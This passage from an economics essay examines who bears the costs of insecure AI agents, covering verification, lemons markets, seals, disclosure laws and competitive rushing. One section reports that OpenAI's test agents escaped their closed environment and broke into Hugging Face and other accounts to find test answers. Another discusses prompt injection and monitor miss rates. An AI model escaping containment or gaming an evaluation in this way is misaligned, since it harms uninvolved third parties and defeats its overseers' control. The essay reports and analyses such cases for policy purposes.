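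A better AI can even lower the firm's profit. The financial firm earns 1.76 with an old system (θ = 0.5) and 1.69 with a new one (θ = 2), so it would keep the old one. Choi does not model competitors, who might push the firm to upgrade anyway.

### Adding other people's losses to the model

So far the firm has counted only its own losses. Choi adds e, the loss to outsiders for each dollar the firm loses, and asks what a regulator who cared about everyone would choose. In the financial-services illustration, with θ at 2, the firm picks a deployment level of 1.84, while a regulator who can control deployment but not security would allow only 0.26.

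The difference is this large because Choi assumes that e is 1 for financial services, meaning that outsiders lose as much as the firm does, and gives no data for this. The next table applies Choi's formulas to other values of e and adds a regulator who can also set the firm's security spending.

| Outside loss per dollar of the firm's own loss | Best deployment if the regulator sets deployment only | Best deployment if the regulator also sets security |
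|---|---|---|
| None | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| $0.10 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| $0.50 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| $1.00 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| $1.50 | 0 | 0 |

If outsiders lose ten cents for each dollar the firm loses, the firm deploys only slightly too much. If they lose $1.50, it should not deploy at all. Using the model to judge real banks requires knowing where they fall between those values, and the surveys of firms' controls don't provide this information. A regulator who sets only deployment is stricter than one who also sets security, because the firm still considers only its own losses when choosing its security, which makes each unit of deployment more dangerous than it should be.

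In this model, much of what looks like too little security is the result of too much deployment. At its preferred deployment of 1.84, the financial firm spends 1.07 on security. If deployment stayed there and outsiders lost as much as the firm, the best spending for everyone would be 2.27, more than twice what the firm spends. But a regulator who set both deployment and security spending would cut deployment to 0.53 and spending to 0.65. The total budget would be smaller, but each unit of deployment would get more than twice as much protection as before. A law that only required bigger security budgets could therefore miss the cheaper solution of deploying less.

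Some of Choi's other simplifications probably matter less for this comparison than the choice of e. The attackers in the model do not respond to what firms do, so the model understates the risks if more capable and more widely deployed agents attract more attacks. It also ignores the help that AI can give defenders, which would reduce the risks. Because Choi studies only one firm, the model has no counterpart to the two firms that infect each other.

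### Free-riding on other firms' checks

Outsiders can also lose money because nobody checked an agent's work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this to become more common. They argue that cheaper computing keeps lowering the cost of having an agent do a task, but checking the result takes skilled people's time, which does not get cheaper in the same way. As a result, there are more tasks that an agent can do for almost nothing but that nobody can afford to check. A firm that uses an agent for these tasks anyway keeps the gains, while others bear part of the risk.

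Suppose, for illustration, that the furniture maker's agent gets one in every 1,000 changes to supplier records wrong, and that each wrong change costs the firm $2,000 and the supplier $6,000. A person can check a change for $5 and always catches the error. On average, each check saves the firm $2 and the supplier $6. The combined saving of $8 is more than the $5 cost, but the firm does not check because it would pay the full $5 to save itself only $2.

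Checking can also produce things that other firms use, such as reliable data for testing agents and people who can recognize a bad result. A firm can wait for others to produce these and benefit without contributing, but if enough firms wait, too little will be produced. For this reason, Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat verification infrastructure as a public good. They also worry about the supply of future checkers. People learn to spot mistakes by doing routine work, so a firm that gives its junior jobs to agents reduces the number of experienced staff available later. The firm has little reason to take this into account, since those staff might have been working for someone else by then.

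The argument's weakest premise is that checking has to stay expensive. If an automated check could do the furniture maker's checking for $1, the firm would buy it for its own benefit, and the supplier would be protected too. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, an automated check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the checker may share the agent's blind spots. Anthropic's test of its own product on one set of commands can't rule that out, but it suggests that human time may limit checking less than they assume, at least for errors as obvious as a destructive command.

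### The Salesloft Drift theft

Salesloft, an American software company, sold firms a chat agent called Drift to talk to potential customers on their websites. Drift held access tokens, or digital keys, to the systems where those firms kept their customer records, so that it could send them information from its chats. Salesforce ran many of these systems. In August 2025 attackers used stolen tokens to copy data out of them. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations might have been affected. The attackers did not have to deceive the AI model, because the tokens already gave them all the access they needed.

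Salesloft paid for an investigation and took Drift offline in early September, which must have cost it business. But the deployers had to do much of the clean-up. Each had to find out what the attackers had copied, replace any passwords or keys in the data, and warn the people affected. Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, found 104 of its access tokens in the copied data and replaced them all. It apologised to its customers and accepted responsibility for choosing the tool. It also told them to replace any password or key they had ever sent to its support staff. These customers had not chosen Drift, and few can have known that Cloudflare used it.

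The costs spread from the vendor to hundreds of deployers and then to their customers, with each victim's share shrinking at each step. If 700 organisations each spent a hypothetical $20,000, the total would be $14 million, but few would fight a long legal dispute to recover $20,000. Salesloft was best placed to protect the tokens. The deployers could have reduced the damage by limiting what Drift could read and keeping passwords out of their customer records, and those who cleaned up after this theft now have a reason to do so. The deployers' customers could do little except stop sending secrets to support staff.

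### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had deliberately switched off some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI (2026) says that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. This was a developer's internal experiment, not a commercial deployment, and no outside attacker had taken over the agents. But the question of who bears the loss is much the same, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

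According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff worked around the clock to remove the intruder, rebuild the affected systems and replace credentials. The company also hired outside forensic specialists and advised users to replace their own access tokens, which left users with a little of the work. Commercial AI models refused to help with the investigation because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the company had to run an openly available model on its own machines. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that the agents reached five customer datasets, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorised software changes that had reached users. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no dollar figure for any of these losses.

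OpenAI found that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services during the incident. They only read from two of the accounts and made use of the other two. OpenAI says it is notifying the services' owners and has seen no evidence of wider damage to the services. The owners presumably still had to spend some time checking for damage themselves.

OpenAI's own costs are easier to estimate. It told a security conference that it had used 3 million hours of computing on specialised AI chips to find out what its agents had done. Three experts consulted for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued that computing at $4 million to $15 million, with about $7 million a likely figure. Some or all of it may have come out of OpenAI's existing research budget, in which case the company's loss was delayed research. OpenAI also halted some of its training for two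 weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). It was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Forlini expected its handling of the incident to affect the share price.

None of that money went to Hugging Face, though OpenAI did help with the forensic work and gave the company access to a programme that offers its models to cyber defenders. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, also asked OpenAI to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build defences against such attacks. OpenAI had not agreed when the article appeared in late July, and nothing obliged it to. The $100 million does not measure Hugging Face's losses, because Delangue wanted it to fund future defences rather than past repairs. A public interest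 law group sued OpenAI over the incident in September, as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

OpenAI was probably the party that could have prevented the break-in most cheaply. According to its technical report, which CyberScoop covered, the behaviour behind the incident began more than two months earlier in OpenAI's own research environment. Delangue told Forlini that he was "not really sure" why any leading AI company would not constantly monitor its agents' logs. But Hugging Face could also have done more. The agents moved through its systems over a weekend. The company has since fixed the weakness that let them in and improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day.

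OpenAI had strong reasons to do better afterwards, even without paying its victim, and most of them came from its fame. Reporters and members of Congress questioned its chief executive, and a video of its staff explaining the incident spread widely online. A furniture maker whose agent broke into a small supplier's systems would attract far less attention, and the supplier might never find out whose agent it was.

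## Why can buyers not tell a secure agent from an insecure one?

Buyers mostly can't tell whether an agent is secure, and in some respects vendors can't either. Buyers have some reason to pay extra for a secure agent, because they bear at least part of the loss when an agent goes wrong, but they will only pay extra for security they can recognise. If they did pay extra, vendors could earn back what they spend on security, and part of the under-investment would disappear without any new law.

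### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what happens when sellers know how good their products are and buyers do not. Anderson applied the argument to computer security. In his example, a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or lemons, worth $1,000 each. Buyers cannot tell them apart and have an even chance of getting a lemon, so they will pay at most the average value, $2,000. Nobody with a good car will sell it for that, so only the lemons are for sale. Once buyers notice, they stop paying more than $1,000.

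The market collapses completely in this example because owners value a good car exactly as much as buyers do. If the owners of good cars were instead moving abroad and would accept $2,500, good cars would stay on sale as long as at least three in four cars were good, because the average car would then be worth at least $2,500 to a buyer. If only half were good, the market would fail as before. Hidden quality therefore does less damage where bad products are rare.

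Unlike the owner of a used car, an agent vendor decides how good its product will be. Suppose better security costs the vendor $300 a year per customer and saves each customer $1,000 a year in expected losses. A customer who could see the difference would pay $600 more, and both sides would gain. A customer who can't see it will pay the same for every agent. If customers believe that half of all vendors provide the better security, they will pay $500 more for any agent on the market. A vendor that provides it keeps $200 of this, while a vendor that doesn't keeps the whole $500. So vendors don't provide it, customers eventually find out, and the extra $500 disappears. Each customer then loses $1,000 a year because no vendor could profit by spending $300 to prevent the loss. Even a customer who could judge security would not pay to prevent other people's losses.

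A vendor might still take care to protect its reputation, but customers do not always punish a breach. In September 2014 a journalist revealed that criminals had been stealing card details from Home Depot, the largest American home-improvement chain. They took 56 million card numbers over several months. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) compared sales at 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, within three miles with sales at 114 that did not, over 20 weeks around the news. Angry customers could switch most easily where a Lowe's was close, so sales should have fallen further there. The study found no such difference.

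The estimate for sales is imprecise, with a margin of error of roughly 18%, compared with about 6% for the number of visits. The method would also miss customers who stayed away from both groups of stores equally. A shopper whose bank refunds a fraudulent payment has less reason to leave than a company whose agent has sent money to a thief, so business customers may react more strongly. Even so, a vendor has less reason to fear losing sales than the theory of reputation supposes.

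### Grigg's objection

Akerlof's argument requires sellers to know the quality of what they sell. Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, doubts that security sellers do. In his example, the seller of a burglar alarm can show that it switches on and beeps, but not that it reduces burglaries. Real burglars will not take part in a test, and a hired one may be less skilled or try different windows. Grigg calls such products silver bullets because people sell them as effective when neither the seller nor the buyer has a good way to check.

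Buyers who cannot judge a product may choose the one that is easiest to justify afterwards. Grigg argues that after a breach, competitors try to show that they are safer than the victim. If the victim uses the same products as everybody else, they have no difference to point to. An industry therefore settles on a list of "best practices", and a firm that tries something new risks extra blame if it fails. Attackers face no such pressure to conform. Grigg recalls that in late 2004 American banking regulators began to insist on two-factor security (a second proof of identity besides a password), and that attackers found a way around it within a year.

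If Grigg is right, the usual remedies for a lemons market will work badly. A vendor that knows its agent is secure can cheaply promise to cover customers' losses, and a vendor that knows its agent is weak cannot, so buyers can infer security from the promise. But if a vendor doesn't know how often its agent will fail, its promise is not good evidence of security. Certificates have a similar problem, because an inspector can confirm that a vendor follows the approved list without knowing whether the list stops attacks. Someone first has to find out how often agents fail and which defenses work. Grigg wants research into better measures of security, more sharing of information about attacks, and regulators who reward experiments instead of conformity.

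Grigg admits that his evidence is anecdotal, and he goes too far if he means that sellers know nothing useful. An agent vendor knows whether it has tested its product, where it stores customers' access tokens, which permissions it switches on by default and what has already gone wrong. The hundreds of firms that used Salesloft's Drift could not see how well Salesloft protected their tokens, but Salesloft could have checked. This is an ordinary lemons problem, and making vendors answer questions would help. But no vendor knows how often next year's attacks will succeed. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, accept that software security can be worse than a lemons market because buyers won't pay for a quality that even the vendor cannot measure.

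### Why test results are hard to use

A buyer can ask for security test results or run tests, but these are less reliable for agents than for many other products because attackers, unlike the concrete wall in a crash test, change their methods after the results come out. When a set of test attacks is public, a vendor can tune its agent to block those attacks, and criminals can read the same list and try something else. The agent's score then improves by more than its security does. Testers can avoid this by hiring skilled people to invent new attacks for each product, but the scores become harder to compare, since one vendor may have faced a better team than another.

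Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt to fool an agent has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table shows the same calculation for other rates. The last row uses the rate from Anthropic's July 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol with an automated check on its actions.

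| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5.8% | 45% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

Small differences in security between good agents matter a great deal and are the hardest to detect. A buyer who tries 100 attacks and sees the agent resist them all learns little. An agent that fails against 1% of attacks would pass that test 37% of the time, and one that fails against 0.1% would pass it 90% of the time.

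Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the deployer. Suppose one attack in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. Repeating a single attack is then usually pointless, but an attacker who tries all 100 will find the one that works and can then use it on every firm with the same agent. A deployer can block a sender after a few suspicious messages, though attackers can change addresses. Dependence also weakens the evidence from tests. If the ten repeats of each scenario in Anthropic's July test usually end the same way, the test is closer to 72 observations than to 720. Zero successes would then be compatible with attacks working in about 4% of such scenarios, not just in a few attempts per thousand.

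Test results also go out of date when an agent changes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, most of which rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Nine let the customer choose between model providers. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents for their own workflows, automatically picks a model from OpenAI's range. The attacks that never succeeded against three Claude models sometimes succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so changing the model can matter as much as changing the vendor. An update may well make an agent safer, but a customer that tested the old version has no direct evidence about the new one.

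A vendor's test also leaves out much of what determines how much damage an attack does. Staufer and colleagues describe a Breeze agent as a joint product of HubSpot and the business that sets it up. HubSpot cannot foresee every way the agent will be used, and the business has no way to inspect the model. HubSpot could measure how often the agent follows hidden instructions, but the loss depends on what the customer has allowed it to do. Vendors could narrow this gap by testing a few standard sets of permissions and publishing a result for each. The furniture maker could then look up the result for a set close to its own.

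### What developers and vendors publish

For most agents, buyers will find no published safety test results. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues collected public information up to the end of 2025 and recorded 45 facts about each of 30 agents. They found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Nine had published scores for how well they did their work. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card (a developer's report on a product's risks and tests) that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it. Of the 13 agents that reached the highest levels of autonomy, only these four had published safety evaluations of the agent.

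Vendors published the least about the safety of enterprise agents. The researchers found no public information for 66% of the safety entries for these agents, compared with 44% for chat agents. Enterprise vendors often leave protection to the customer. Seven of the 13 enterprise agents offered optional guardrails but documented no closed environment to run in. The researchers did not test any agents, and a vendor may do careful work without publishing it. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies sent substantial comments. Large customers can also ask for documents under a confidentiality agreement, which a small furniture maker probably can't do.

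Buyers should normally be suspicious of a vendor that publishes no security test results, since a vendor whose agent had done well in a fair test would want to say so. But they can't infer a bad result if the vendor never ran the test. The inference is also weaker if a good result would bring in few customers while a bad one could appear in a lawsuit, and a vendor in that position may choose not to test.

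Lists of past incidents don't reliably show buyers which agents are secure. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents. One was Claude Code, the only agent with public information in all eight safety categories. Popular and well-documented products attract researchers who look for flaws, so another agent may have a clean record only because nobody has checked it.

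Some of the numbers developers have published since then can be compared. Anthropic's test used the same 72 scenarios on Claude and on GPT-5.6 Sol with similar checks, so the difference between them is informative, though Anthropic chose the scenarios and had an interest in the result. The CapLite comparison ran six set-ups on the same models and tasks, so its ranking of defences is also useful. Figures from different tests are harder to compare. Attacks on undefended agents succeeded 16.7% of the time in the CapLite paper, while the starting rate in the ActGuard comparison was 51%, but that gap may come entirely from differences in models, tasks and attacks.

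Even figures for one product can confuse a buyer. Anthropic reported that its automated monitoring missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, 11% of the dangerous commands in its experiment on human approval, and 7% of simulated attacks after improvements. Yet none of the 720 attempts in the July test succeeded. These results can all be correct, because the monitor may have changed between tests, and in the July test the model itself could refuse an attack before the monitor had to act. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of the four numbers. To interpret one, a buyer needs to know the model version, the agent's permissions, how many times the attackers could try, whether they could adapt, and what counted as a success.

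### Seals and audit reports

Buyers who can't interpret tests may rely on a certificate from someone who can. Website privacy seals were an early version of this idea, and they did not always work. TRUSTe was the best-known American organisation that awarded them. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked TRUSTe's judgement against data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs each site offered and scanned them for spyware.

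Of 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these measures, compared with 2.5% of the roughly 528,000 sites without it. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones had the seal, so a visitor who saw it should have become slightly more suspicious. Economists call this adverse selection, because the worst sites were the most eager to get the seal.

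The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type of address. It also held among sites that offered downloads or asked for email addresses, which had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so he was not a neutral judge of its data, but that does not explain why one seal did so much worse than another. Only three of 287 sites with the stricter BBBOnLine privacy seal (about 1%) were untrustworthy, although with so few failures their advantage over uncertified sites could be due to chance.

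TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both sides could be right, because they were measuring different things. TRUSTe's rules dealt mostly with what a site disclosed about its use of personal data, so a site could send hundreds of emails a week, or bundle advertising software with its downloads, and keep the seal.

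TRUSTe also had little reason to be strict. Sites paid it up to $7,999 a year for their certificates, so each rejection cost it money. Edelman reports that TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints in about three years and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Anderson noticed the same weakness in government-backed product evaluations, where the vendor pays and can look for the evaluator that asks the fewest questions. BBBOnLine avoided some of this by checking applicants in more detail, but its process was slow, and it had issued only 631 privacy seals before it closed the scheme to new applicants.

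Companies that buy business software often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor hired by the vendor gives an opinion on the vendor's controls, such as those over who can access customers' data. Staufer and colleagues found that standards of this type were much more common than published safety tests. Only five of the 30 agents they studied had no compliance standard on record. HubSpot lists SOC 2 among its certifications for Breeze and says that a security firm, PacketLabs, tried to break into the product, but it does not publish the test's methods or results.

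The controls in a SOC 2 report matter. The thieves who used Drift needed only stolen tokens, and an auditor can examine how a vendor protects its tokens. But a vendor can pass the audit without anyone testing its agent with a false invoice, so the report doesn't prove that the agent resists prompt injection. A buyer who assumes it does is making the same mistake as a website visitor who thought a TRUSTe seal meant the site wouldn't send junk mail.

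A fair test of SOC 2 would follow Edelman's study of websites and compare how often vendors with and without a report have serious incidents. The vendors compared should be of similar size and sell similar products. Otherwise the audits could look useless, because large vendors are more likely both to pay for an audit and to attract attackers. Certificates designed for agents, such as AIUC-1, which its creators link to insurance, should have to pass the same test.

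### Does compulsory disclosure work?

Governments can also force firms to reveal bad news, and evidence from ordinary software is encouraging. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) studied how quickly vendors repaired security flaws, using records from SecurityFocus, a security information service, and CERT, an American centre that coordinates reports of such flaws. Publishing a flaw raised the instantaneous probability of a patch nearly two and a half times.

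The instantaneous probability is the chance that a vendor which has not yet repaired a flaw will do so at that moment, so multiplying it by two and a half does not mean two and a half times as many patches. If the chance is 1% a day while flaws are secret, half of them have a patch after about 69 days. If disclosure raises it to 2.5%, half have one after about 27 days. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than others.

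Attackers also read public disclosures of flaws. Anderson and Moore describe research by Arora and others in which attacks increased at first after disclosure, while the number of reported flaws fell over time. People who find flaws therefore often tell the vendor privately before telling the public. This approach suits agent flaws that a vendor can repair, such as an unsafe default permission or a badly stored token. It suits prompt injection less well, because no patch removes the underlying weakness. A vendor might quickly block the exact wording of a published attack, but the next attacker would reword it.

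Breach-notification laws require firms to tell people when someone has stolen their data. They might work by frightening firms into better security or by prompting victims to protect themselves. Forty-five American states had passed such laws by the end of 2009, at different times, which let researchers compare them. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, found that the laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1%.

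Romanosky and colleagues describe their method in an earlier version of the paper, where they estimated a reduction of 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. They counted the identity thefts that people in each of the 50 states reported to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, in every half-year from 2002 to 2009, which gave them 800 observations. They then compared the change in a state after its law took effect with the change over the same period in states without one. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between states and of national trends. They also adjusted for income, unemployment, population, other types of fraud and related credit laws.

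The effect is modest partly because most identity theft has other causes, such as a stolen wallet. Breaches accounted for up to 35% of the cases with a known cause. If the laws reduced only thefts caused by breaches, a 6.1% fall in all reported identity theft would mean those thefts fell by at least 17%. However, the data come from people who chose to complain, and the laws may have changed how many did so. The researchers tried to correct for this by counting newspaper mentions of identity theft. They found no sign that stricter laws worked better, and only limited evidence of how long the benefit lasted.

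Later studies disagree about whether the laws work. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) found no reduction in the number or size of breaches, or in later misuse of the data. Breach counts can mislead, though, because notification laws reveal breaches that firms would once have kept quiet, which is why Romanosky and colleagues studied identity theft instead. Increased reporting could hide a real fall in breaches, but it would not so easily explain why misuse of the data did not fall either.

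*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) suggests that a notification law's effect depends on its details. Kesari compared each state with a weighted mixture of other states that had followed a similar path before the law changed. Basic notification laws reduced identity-theft reports by about 3 to 5%. Laws that also required firms to notify a state regulator reduced them by about 10%, as did laws that covered encrypted data. Laws that made firms announce even low-risk breaches were followed by an increase of about 5%, possibly because people who receive many unimportant warnings stop reading them.

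Kesari concludes that the most effective provisions help people limit the harm, while trying to shame firms may backfire. This fits the evidence from Home Depot, where publicity did not visibly drive customers away. For agents, it suggests that publicly listing companies to embarrass them would do less good than promptly warning the people affected and sending detailed reports to someone who can investigate.

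### What an agent incident report would need to contain

In a breach notice, a firm usually tells people that it has lost their data. A buyer comparing agents needs to know much more about how the incident happened. The next table gives an invented example of what the furniture maker might report after paying the false invoice.

| What to record | The furniture maker's entry | What others could learn |
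|---|---|---|
| Product, model and version | Invoice agent 4.2, with the model's name and date | Whether they run the same combination |
| The agent's authority | Could edit bank details and pay up to $50,000 | Whether the permissions made the loss possible |
| Route of the attack | Hidden text in an emailed attachment | What to test for |
| Controls in use | Malware filter on email, no check on changed bank details | Which control failed or was missing |
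| Attempts and workload | One success, 40 blocked attempts, 12,000 invoices handled | How often attacks succeed |
| Losses | $48,000 to the firm, three weeks' delay for the supplier | How much of the harm fell on others |
| Discovery | The supplier complained after 21 days | How long such incidents stay hidden |

The entry for attempts and workload is probably the easiest to forget, but without it a buyer can't tell whether ten incidents occurred in a thousand tasks or a million. The entry for authority is needed because otherwise a vendor could blame every loss on the customer's settings, and the customer could blame the product.

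Reports from victims alone would have the same weakness as IBM's 97% figure, because both leave out firms without incidents. A sample of those firms would also need to answer the same questions about versions, permissions and controls.

Few firms would volunteer all this because, as Grigg points out, a firm that shares information about a breach bears the embarrassment while its competitors get most of the benefit, so each firm prefers the others to go first. A legal duty to report removes that choice. Kesari's results favour sending the full report to a regulator and leaving out trivial events. The regulator could publish rates for each product and withhold the details of an attack until the vendor has had time to respond. Existing duties, such as those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, could include the extra questions.

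A reporting duty can also make firms that monitor their agents closely look worse than firms that do not, because they will find more incidents. The furniture maker would have had nothing to report if the timber supplier had not complained. Deployers would therefore have to keep records of what their agents read and did, and someone would occasionally have to check the records of firms that reported no incidents.

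## Does competition make firms deploy agents before securing them?

Competition gives developers and vendors a strong reason to release agents early, but it puts less pressure on the firms that deploy them. A vendor that launches six months late may find that its customers have settled on a rival's agent and don't want to switch. The furniture maker's customers don't know or care whether an agent handles its invoices. If the company waits six months to deploy one, it loses six months of savings but can then buy a product that is probably better.

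Deployers still compete on cost. Suppose the invoice agent would save $20,000 a month and proper permissions take three months to set up. Waiting costs the furniture maker $60,000, which is worth paying if the delay lowers its expected losses by more than that. If a rival skips the work and passes its savings on to customers, waiting costs more because the furniture maker also loses sales. This could matter in a trade with thin margins, though few furniture makers spend enough on handling invoices for an agent to change their prices much. The firm can also avoid most of the dilemma by letting the agent prepare payments, but not send them, for the first three months. Choi's model leaves out pressure from rivals because it has only one firm, and the surveys in which executives felt pressure to approve AI projects barely distinguish fear of rivals from hope of savings.

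### Why vendors gain from launching early

Anderson traced vendors' haste to three features of software markets. A product is often worth more to each user when many other people use it. The first copy is expensive to make and further copies cost almost nothing, so vendors that compete only on price charge too little to recover their costs. And customers who have built their work around a product find it expensive to leave. Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant firm, so getting in quickly is extremely important. Anderson therefore thought Microsoft's supposed philosophy of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was perfectly rational, though cynics blamed it on Bill Gates's character.

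Switching costs also determine how much an early lead is worth. Anderson cites a result that a vendor's customer base should be worth the total cost of switching for all its customers. If moving to another agent costs a firm $5,000, because someone has to reconnect accounts, rewrite instructions and retrain colleagues, then 1,000 customers are worth $5 million. A vendor that could win those customers by launching three months early would profit from postponing its security work unless the delay cost it more than $5 million.

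This reasoning probably fits agent vendors better than model developers. Some agents let customers choose between model providers, and a firm that can change the model from a menu has little reason to stay with the developer that reached the market first. Replacing the whole agent is harder, and gets harder as the firm connects more accounts and add-ons to it.

### Courting outside builders

People choose an operating system partly for the programs that run on it, so its owner has to attract programmers as well as users. Anderson argues that owners of successful platforms try even harder to attract programmers than to attract users. Mandatory security makes programmers' work harder, and those who dislike the rules can write for a rival platform instead. Windows 95 and 98 therefore came with little security. Windows NT had access controls, but they were often irrelevant because most applications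 ran with an administrator's privileges or needed equally dangerous services.

Once users depend on a platform's add-ons, its owner can be stricter with builders, who now need access to those users. But a restriction that would have caused little disruption at the start may by then break thousands of add-ons that rely on the old permissions. This gives the owner a reason to keep delaying the restriction or to make it optional.

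OpenClaw, a free open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, followed much of this pattern in 2026. *ClawdPwned* describes people connecting it to workplace chat, financial accounts and social media, and counts more than 141,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The security vendor Adversa AI says the internet-scanning company Censys saw the number of publicly exposed copies grow from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in under a week. Adversa AI also says that anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish add-ons, called skills, in OpenClaw's marketplace.

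Criminals also targeted OpenClaw. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes more than 230 harmful skills that researchers found between 27 January and 1 February, many of them posing as cryptocurrency trading or social media tools. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more, including two that stole information from Macs.

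The agent's own code had many flaws as well. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories, or notices of flaws, between 31 January and 15 April. The largest groups concerned the gateway that other programs use to reach the agent (121), the agent's connections to message channels (119) and the component that decides which commands it may run (77). Only 11 concerned the model's context window, the text it works from. Most of these flaws seem to have been in ordinary code, which more work before release could have improved, whereas prompt injection has no complete fix.

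Nobody knows how much harm followed. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of over 500,000 internet-facing copies, of which more than 15,000 could be taken over through known flaws. Longform.social gives a much lower Censys count of 63,070 live copies in late March. A commercial agent with fewer advisories may simply have been inspected less.

OpenClaw 2.0 came out at the end of August. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists shared cloud sessions and a rebuilt browser app among its features. *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (ClawBeat, 2026), a summary of an article in The Register, adds that the release had a closed environment for untrusted code that was off by default. Its new store for passwords and keys did not encrypt them on disk.

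There is some evidence, though, that OpenClaw became safer during 2026. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical, and that OpenClaw fixed everything it could act on. *ASTELD* had recorded several critical flaws earlier in the year. The two counts come from different searches, so the comparison is only rough.

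OpenClaw spread much faster than anyone secured it, but that doesn't prove competition was to blame. A programmer who gives away a project might release it just as early without rivals.

### A rushing game

An invented game shows how competition could make firms deploy agents before securing them. Two vendors are about to launch similar agents, and each can either rush or wait to secure its product first. The table gives one vendor's profit in millions of dollars.

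| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor waits | 6 | 1 |
| Vendor rushes | 8 | 3 |

If the rival waits, the vendor earns $8 million by rushing and $6 million by waiting. If the rival rushes, the vendor earns $3 million by rushing and $1 million by waiting. Rushing earns the vendor $2 million more in either case, so both vendors rush and earn $3 million each, although each would have earned $6 million if both had waited.

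Promising to wait does not help, because each vendor still gains $2 million by breaking its promise. This is a reason to be cautious about voluntary commitments. According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, and most such efforts remain voluntary.

With an expected penalty of 3 for rushing, a vendor that rushes alone earns 5 instead of 8, and one that rushes alongside its rival earns nothing instead of 3. Waiting is better in both cases, so both vendors wait and neither pays the penalty. Any expected penalty above 2 would have the same effect. For example, a $30 million fine with a 10% chance of enforcement gives an expected penalty of $3 million. If the chance fell to 5%, the expected penalty would be $1.5 million, and both vendors would go back to rushing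 and occasionally pay the fine.

The result depends on how much an early lead is worth. If customers could switch agents easily, a vendor that rushed alone might earn only 5. It would then prefer to wait as long as its rival waited, and a believable promise to wait would be enough, as it was for the two business partners who could infect each other.

Vendors that face the same choice with every new release may also hold back from rushing. Suppose each vendor waits as long as the other does, but rushes every later release once the other has rushed. A vendor that rushes first gains 2 now and loses 3 in every later release, so it should keep waiting if it values profit from the next release at least 40% as much as profit today. But this works only if each vendor can tell whether the other cut corners, and security is hard to judge from outside. The threat of losing later profit may also be weak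 if the first release decides who dominates the market, because there may be little left to compete for.

The table also leaves out the effects on customers. If waiting would prevent $4 million of their losses but deprive them of useful work worth $10 million, they would be better off if firms deployed the agents early.

### Selling first and fixing later

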